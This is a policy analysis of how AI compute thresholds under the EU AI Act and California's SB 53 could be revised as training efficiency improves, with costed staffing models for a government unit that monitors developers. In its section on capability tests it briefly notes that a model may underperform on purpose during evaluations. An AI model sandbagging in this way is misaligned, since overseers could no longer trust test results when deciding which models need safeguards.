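The EU can respond to an efficiency advance by changing the threshold or by bringing a single model under the rules. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements (European Commission, *Article 51*). It does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under an existing law without passing a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

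artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* sets out the procedure in Article 97. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time. Either institution can also block a particular act within three months, and can extend that period by another three.

A scanning unit's finding would not automatically justify a lower figure under this law. The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced models" as a group that changes over time, which would mean the threshold should follow the frontier. A 5.5x fall in the compute needed for last year's capability is weak evidence about this year's frontier, where developers may be using more compute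 than ever. The finding would matter if someone could match the best current models with a fraction of their compute. Staff reporting to the Commission would therefore need to estimate the smallest training run that could match those models, as well as the fall in compute for a fixed capability.

Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on local firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move it to 10^26 and review it periodically. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note. But in April, Bertuzzi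 (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The official text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it by December.

The second route starts with the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then designate the model under Article 51(1)(b), even if its training compute was below 10^25. It must consider criteria including the model's size, data, capabilities and number of users. This route suits a sudden efficiency advance at one developer, because the Commission can cover that developer's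 model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the Commission has appointed 60 people to the panel for two-year terms. No alert appears to have become public by December 2026. The Commission made its first formal demands for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety and security, and the other covered transparency and copyright. Neither set focused on training efficiency.

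The Act also reduces the harm from a threshold that is too low, because a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 requires a review every year but gives the reviewers less power. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider:

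- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three favour a FLOP count over most alternatives. The department must also aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", so, as in Europe, a fall in the compute needed for an old capability is not enough on its own to justify changing the threshold.

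The department can only advise the Legislature, so changing the 10^26 figure would require a new law. The California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) describes the department's role as offering guidance on which companies the law should cover. The department stopped taking comments for its first report on 1 June 2026. If the Legislature passed a bill in 2027 that took effect in January 2028, the comments behind it would be at least 19 months old. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 6x at the 3x rate and about 80x at the 16x rate.

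Private disclosures would be hard to fit into this process. The California Department of Technology told people using the form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page not to submit confidential information and warned that it might publish their responses with their names, so a developer could not sensibly use the form to report an unpublished advance. The department would need a separate confidential channel, or a summary from a body that already had one.

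The first report had no visible effect by December 2026. In August, the register entry in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no reports, and the deadline had not yet passed. In November, a four-person panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). These disclosures could give the department early warning of faster algorithmic progress, though they would not measure that progress.

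### Is a compute threshold still worth revising?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. Training compute can be measured early and verified by outsiders, among other practical advantages, and they add that a developer can't easily evade the threshold without making its model worse. In their scheme, the threshold determines which models a developer must report and test, and the test results determine which safeguards it must adopt. Precautions can also start at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless.

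Hooker objects that the link between compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed threshold to be useful. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when a model is used can all make a small model more capable. She cites Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. She adds that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that neither the US government nor the EU justified its choice of threshold.

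The gap between Falcon and Llama-3 8B is smaller in FLOP than in parameters. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but its developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens and by six gives 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 x 10^23 for Llama-3 8B, about a fivefold difference. That is still large for models released about seven months apart, although Falcon may have been inefficient for its time.

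Independent evidence supports Hooker's point about prediction. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that models developed on the way to GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. The article still favours a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold.

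The main disagreement is about how quickly the link between compute and risk changes. Heim and Koessler expected it to shift gradually, and wanted the US government to check at least every couple of months whether its threshold needed updating. In two months, the compute requirement falls by about 1.2x at the 3x rate and 1.6x at the 16x rate, which a regulator could tolerate. Between California's yearly reviews, it falls by 3x or 16x. Evidence since 2024 makes Hooker's worry about speed more convincing, and no existing procedure checks thresholds as often as Heim and Koessler wanted. Her objection is weaker against a low threshold that triggers only notification and basic tests, because officials can leave a wide margin for error with little downside.

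Hooker instead proposes a threshold that moves automatically to a set percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. A percentile would spare officials from estimating algorithmic progress, but it would always select the same share of models. If developers released 200 models in a year and the rule covered the top 5 per cent, it would cover ten, however many were dangerous. Developers also could not know their models' rank before the end of the year, unless officials used the previous year's distribution.

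### Alternatives to training compute

| Test for coverage | Can a developer tell before training? | Effect of an efficiency advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Dangerous models can fall below the threshold | Needs frequent revision |
| Effective compute | Only by forecast | None, if staff measure the gain correctly | Relies on confidential comparisons |
| Capability tests | No | None | Tests can miss a capability |
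| Training cost | Yes, approximately | Weakens faster than a FLOP threshold | Cheaper chips weaken it too |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | None directly | Misses small companies and state bodies |

Effective compute is the FLOP used in a training run multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed older method. A run of 2 x 10^25 FLOP with methods five times as efficient would count as 10^26. A threshold based on effective compute would account for each developer's own methods, so one company's secret advance would not lower the limit for its rivals. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, because researchers have not agreed on a measure of performance and regulators would struggle to verify the figures. Developers would also have a strong reason to understate their gains. A scanning unit could make verification easier, but only with much better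 access than any government has today.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. However, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a developer or a model may underperform on purpose. Tests also take place during or after training, and someone has to decide which models to test. They therefore work better after a compute filter than in place of one. If the tests are good, officials can set the filter low and worry less about the exact rate of algorithmic progress.

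A spending threshold becomes outdated sooner than a compute threshold because it is affected by cheaper chips as well as better methods. If the compute requirement falls 3x a year and the price of computation halves every two years, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $24 million next year. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, still see a use for a spending threshold alongside a compute threshold, with the rule applying to a developer who crosses either. A developer can avoid using compute by paying people to write text, which is expensive, or save money by using a lot of compute to generate text with models. They would update both thresholds every three or six months, and count the compute a developer used on teacher models for distillation.

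SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. This spares small companies, but it can't restore coverage of a model that has fallen below the compute threshold. To do that, the law would have to cover companies that meet either test.

### When no threshold would be low enough

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett considers a stricter system, in which governments prohibit training above a compute threshold and monitor the data centres capable of it. Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but only until dangerous models can be trained on clusters that nobody monitors. They would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters until this became infeasible.

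How soon this happens depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Eight chips, each sustaining 4 x 10^14 operations a second, can perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, it would come within reach of those eight chips in about six years at the 3x rate and two and a half years at the 16x rate. It could take longer if most advances favour large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, or happen sooner if people can distil a stronger model.

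Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He expects governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some research, and perhaps interview researchers regularly to check compliance. Restrictions on people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. He also thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, and so should act early. Better scanning could at most narrow the estimate of how much time is left.

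Barnett accepts that his argument applies less directly to rules based on legal liability or on companies reporting their safety results. A large company that sells a model openly can still report it under the EU AI Act or SB 53, whatever others train on small clusters. Those laws would fail more gradually, first missing small developers and those that operate in secret.

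## How many staff the work needs as developers multiply

Some of a scanning unit's work, mainly reading papers and repeating published experiments, stays about the same however many developers there are. The rest grows with every company the unit questions. No government appears to have published a staffing plan for such a unit, so the workload figures below are invented. Budgets and pay at existing bodies still give a fair idea of whether a government could afford the unit.

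### A workload model

Suppose staff interview each developer every three months, and each developer's round takes three people five days to prepare, hold the meetings and write up the answers. That comes to 3 x 5 x 4 = 60 staff-days per developer a year. If one person works 220 days a year, 10 developers need 600 / 220 = 2.7 full-time staff, and 40 developers need 10.9.

The staff time needed to read and replicate papers doesn't depend on the number of developers. In the earlier invented example, staff screened 10,000 papers a year, kept 118 for closer study and tested 21 of those in larger runs. If screening takes six minutes a paper and a full record for each of the 118 takes two days, reading uses 361 staff-days a year. If a small test for each of the 118 takes three days of staff time and a larger test for each of the 21 takes ten, replication uses 564.

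Staff also have to check what developers tell them. Allow 40 days a year per developer for going through compute records and testing released models. They may then want to compare developers with one another, and n developers make n(n-1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 developers and 780 for 40. At one day per pair a year, the whole workload is

staff-days = 925 + 100n + n(n-1)/2

| Task (staff-days a year) | 10 developers | 20 developers | 40 developers |
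|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 361 | 361 | 361 |
| Replication | 564 | 564 | 564 |
| Interviews | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Checking answers | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Comparing pairs | 45 | 190 | 780 |
| Total | 1,970 | 3,115 | 5,705 |
| Full-time staff | 9.0 | 14.2 | 25.9 |

With four times as many developers, the work needs a little under three times as many staff. The number of pairs of developers to compare grows fastest, but at one day per pair, comparisons would take more time than interviews only if there were more than 121 developers. Because every developer answers the same questions, staff can mostly compare each company with the group and examine a pair only when the two companies' answers conflict. If staff spent five days on every pair, 40 developers would require another 14 people.

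The allowance for interviews and checks is probably too low. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took roughly 138 staff-days (two and a half people for eleven weeks), compared with the model's 100 staff-days per developer per year. METR was studying a broader question, but at that rate, interviews and checks for 40 developers would take 25 people instead of 18.

Renting chips could cost more than staff. Each on-site test of an efficiency gain reported by a developer would take about $530,000 in rented chips, so one test a year at every developer would cost $5.3 million for 10 developers and $21 million for 40. Unless developers paid for the chips, the unit would have to limit these tests to the few reported gains that could change a threshold.

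### How many developers and models to expect

The most detailed public forecast is of the number of models rather than developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected the compute used for AI to grow about 4.1x a year. They assumed developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their middle estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

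| Year | Total models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

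In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26, according to Epoch AI figures that Kumar and Manning cite. Linear interpolation between Kumar and Manning's estimates for the end of 2024 (23 and 0) and the end of 2025 gives about 29 and 2 for that month. The match is close, but the test is weak because it covers only a few months. The intervals from their method also contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, though some counts were near the edge.

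No comparable count for late 2026 appears to be public. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models might soon pass 10^25. This is consistent with a rise from 45 to 77 during the year, but is too vague to confirm it.

The forecast may be too low, because it relies on a database of notable models that leaves out obscure ones. This matters less near the frontier, where almost any model is notable. The number of models that a particular law covers could also be lower or higher than the forecast. For example, the EU AI Act doesn't apply to models available only in China, but it may apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

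Kumar and Manning do not forecast the number of developers, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Their middle forecast implies about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, which would mean about 24 developers if each released two models a year, or about 12 if each released four. Their high forecast implies 105 new models, or about 52 developers at two a year. Forty developers is therefore a high but believable number for a unit to plan for.

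The group at the frontier should grow much more slowly. The forecast is for about 15 new models a year near the scale of the largest run, which implies only seven or eight developers if each trains two. The number depends on how concentrated training compute is. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5 per cent, as many as 20 can. Kumar and Manning gave more weight to the lower shares because they expected more companies to join.

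A unit starting now would have about a dozen developers to follow. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, named seven leading American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and ByteDance in China and Mistral in France bring the total to twelve. The Chinese companies might well refuse interviews. Staff would then spend less time interviewing but have more to work out from technical reports and released models.

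The unit's own findings could add to its workload. If officials had lowered a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 in response to an efficiency advance, the number of models above it would have risen from 24 to 77 under the middle forecast. Falling compute requirements also let more developers reach a given capability, so some of the companies worth questioning would have smaller budgets.

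### The people such a unit needs

Engineers who have trained large models would be the hardest to hire. They would judge whether a method is plausible, repeat experiments, and notice when a developer leaves something out. In testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy researcher Tim Fist argued that government work on advanced AI requires people who have worked with frontier-scale models. He noted that such people are often in their twenties and almost all outside government, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45.

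Measurement specialists would design the tests and estimate gains and their uncertainty. They would need to know statistics and machine learning, but would not need to have worked at a frontier developer. Experienced interviewers could come from auditing or financial regulation, as long as an engineer joins them. The unit would also need security staff to protect its records, and lawyers who understand trade secrets and competition law.

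If the unit sat inside an existing testing institute, it could share the lawyers, most of the security staff and some of the measurement specialists. The engineers could divide their time between replication and interviews, which would probably make them better at both. But developers may restrict how far the unit can share people across companies. If they insisted that nobody who interviewed one company could ever interview another, headcount would rise far more than workload. With three people in each interview, 10 developers would require 30 interviewers and 40 would require 120, each spending only 20 days a year on interviews.

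Hiring from developers can also cause political trouble. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the US testing centre in April 2026, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A unit that wants staff with recent experience of frontier training can recruit from few places besides the companies it will question.

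### Staff, budgets and pay today

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff. It lists monitoring AI development as part of its work, but does not say how many people do this or how many track training algorithms. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the government has since announced a further £120 million. Most of AISI's job offers pay £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and the institute adds a pension contribution of about 29 per cent of base salary.

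The US centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), is much smaller than its British counterpart, AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts the ratio at almost one to six because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan in the US centre's funds. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. No exact headcount for the US centre appears to be public.

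The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary standards, model testing and assessments of international competition among its duties. It does not mention training efficiency. The centre could arguably study efficiency as part of its work on competition, but would have to take staff from other duties.

Comparable current figures for the EU AI Office are harder to find. The office can call on the AI Act's scientific panel, but nobody has said how many of the panel's 60 members study training methods. Each of the three bodies may therefore have nobody whose main job is to track efficiency advances.

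Low government pay limits how quickly this could change. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scale at around $250,000, well below what companies pay even typical AI specialists. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Fist thought NIST, the centre's parent institute, was a good home for a technical team because it has flexible hiring rules and pays relatively well for a government agency.

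In May 2026 the Institute for Progress published cost estimates for the US centre that can also be used to price a scanning unit. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for a technical post, or about $350,000 with employment costs, and one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. It added 10 per cent for other overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contractors and compute. On these assumptions, the nine people needed for 10 developers, plus one support worker, would cost about $4.5 million a year. The 26 needed for 40 developers, plus four support workers, would cost about $13.6 million, more than the US centre's yearly allocation.

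The larger unit would have about $0.9 million a year for compute. Replicating the published research would use about $400,000 of that if staff ran everything three times, and the rest would cover only one on-site test at a developer.

### The Institute for Progress's proposals

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of two versions of the US centre. A limited version would cost $26 million a year, run basic tests and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million and carry out all the tasks the government's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, close to the cost of the limited version. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Kratsios at the July hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million.

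Even the $84 million version does not clearly include a scanning unit. It allows $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running tests, enough for about 39 people at $350,000 each. They would have to test American and foreign models repeatedly, study how other countries use AI and work with intelligence agencies. A scanning unit for 40 developers would take up two thirds of those posts.

In August, the Institute for Progress called $84 million and 184 staff a minimum. It also proposed placing government staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and unreleased models in use. This would reveal far more than quarterly interviews but require many more people. Two full-time staff per company would mean 20 posts at 10 companies, compared with 2.7 for the interviews. At 40 companies it would mean 80 posts, nearly half of the proposed 184. Placing staff makes sense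 for the few companies most likely to have unpublished advances.

Staff might have less work if companies followed another of the think tank's recommendations and published how much of their progress comes from better algorithms, better data, distillation and other sources, measured in effective compute. Staff would then know much of what they need before an interview began. The Institute for Progress argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general technical facts already, so publishing them would reveal little. But it does not recommend making these disclosures compulsory, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest that companies consider details about their own progress valuable. The think tank also wants US intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese developers, which may be the only way to learn about unpublished advances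 at companies that refuse to talk.

### FinCEN as a comparison

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects reports of suspicious activity from banks. Egan and Heim base their scheme for cloud companies on it, and cite the 2024 federal budget request, which included $229 million for FinCEN and funding for 350 staff. Those 350 staff are more than 13 times the 26 people in the largest version of the workload model.

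The comparison with FinCEN shows that the US government is willing to pay for a large specialist unit that handles confidential information from companies, but a scanning unit wouldn't necessarily need 350 people. FinCEN is a regulator and an investigator as well as an intelligence unit, and it deals with a whole financial industry instead of a few dozen developers. Recognising suspicious payments also takes different skills from judging new optimisers.

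FinCEN can also rely on banks to handle most of the reporting work. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, about 180 times FinCEN's proposed budget. But few banks complied with the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports. A scanning unit could likewise ask developers to fill in most of its records, but few might comply if it had no legal power to penalise them.

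### Ways to cover more developers

Staff would save the most time by giving riskier developers more attention. Suppose they rank 40 developers by risk, interview the top 10 every three months and the other 30 once a year, and spend 10 days instead of 40 checking each of those 30. If they also compare pairs of developers only within the top 10, the total falls from 5,705 staff-days to 2,720, or about 12 people. The top group might also stay manageable, since the forecast number of new models close in scale to the largest training run barely changes from year to year.

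If staff rank developers by compute, they will neglect a small company that has found a way to need less of it, which is the kind of company the unit should find. A published cut-off would also encourage evasion. After US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers divided their money into smaller amounts, and Congress later made this a crime. A developer could similarly divide a large project into smaller ones to stay in the lower group. Staff could reduce both problems by moving a company to a higher group whenever its models perform better than its compute and published methods would predict.

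Random sampling would give the lower group less reason to assume that nobody is looking. If staff interviewed 10 of the 30 smaller developers each year, chosen at random, they would get a reasonable estimate of how fast the group's methods were improving. But a single exception can make a threshold fail, and if only one company had an important secret, staff would have a one-in-three chance of choosing it in any year and a 44 per cent chance of missing it two years in a row.

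Automated reading would help a small unit more than a large one. A perfect tool would remove 18 per cent of the work with 10 developers but only 6 per cent with 40, because most of the additional work is with companies. If AI agents also took over all the replication, the reductions would rise to 47 and 16 per cent. The main risk is that a tool rejects an important paper and nobody notices. If staff used AI on interview notes, they could also send one developer's secrets to a model that a rival operates, so they would need to run an open-weight model on their own computers.

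Contractors could provide skills that the unit needs only occasionally, such as knowledge of a particular number format. The Institute for Progress wants the US centre to organise a group of outside evaluators. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a separate laboratory, partly because federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit quickly. But contractors may also work for developers, and they take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends. The unit would do better to use them to replicate public research than to conduct interviews.

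Secondments, in which people join for a fixed period and then return to their old employer, suit researchers who would not accept a government career. Kratsios spoke of recruiting people for "tours of duty", and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited guest researchers to help the centre. But secondments bring constant turnover. If everyone in a unit of 26 stayed for two years, the unit would replace 13 people a year. If each newcomer needed three months to become useful, it would lose the equivalent of about three full-time staff. After four years, 52 former staff would remember what developers had told them, and some would probably work for those developers. The Institute for Progress considers temporary assignments a stopgap that could not support even its limited version of the centre.

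Governments could also divide the work. If the UK, the US and the EU each interviewed the same 10 developers every three months, they would use 1,800 staff-days a year and get much the same answers. One shared set of interviews would take 600. AISI and the US centre already have an agreement to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes an international network of institutes that works on AI measurement. The Egmont Group is a much larger example from finance, through which 166 national financial-intelligence units share information.

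Each developer would have to agree to the sharing, and a leak from any one government would expose what it had told all of them. Partners can also become unreliable. When the US centre stopped publishing its assessments, a British unit that had relied on it for American developers might have had to start again. If one team misjudged a company, all three governments would make the same mistake. The governments could start more safely by agreeing on the questions and units of measurement, each interviewing the developers it has the best access to, and exchanging only ranges for the efficiency gains. Two governments could still question the most important developers separately and compare their results.
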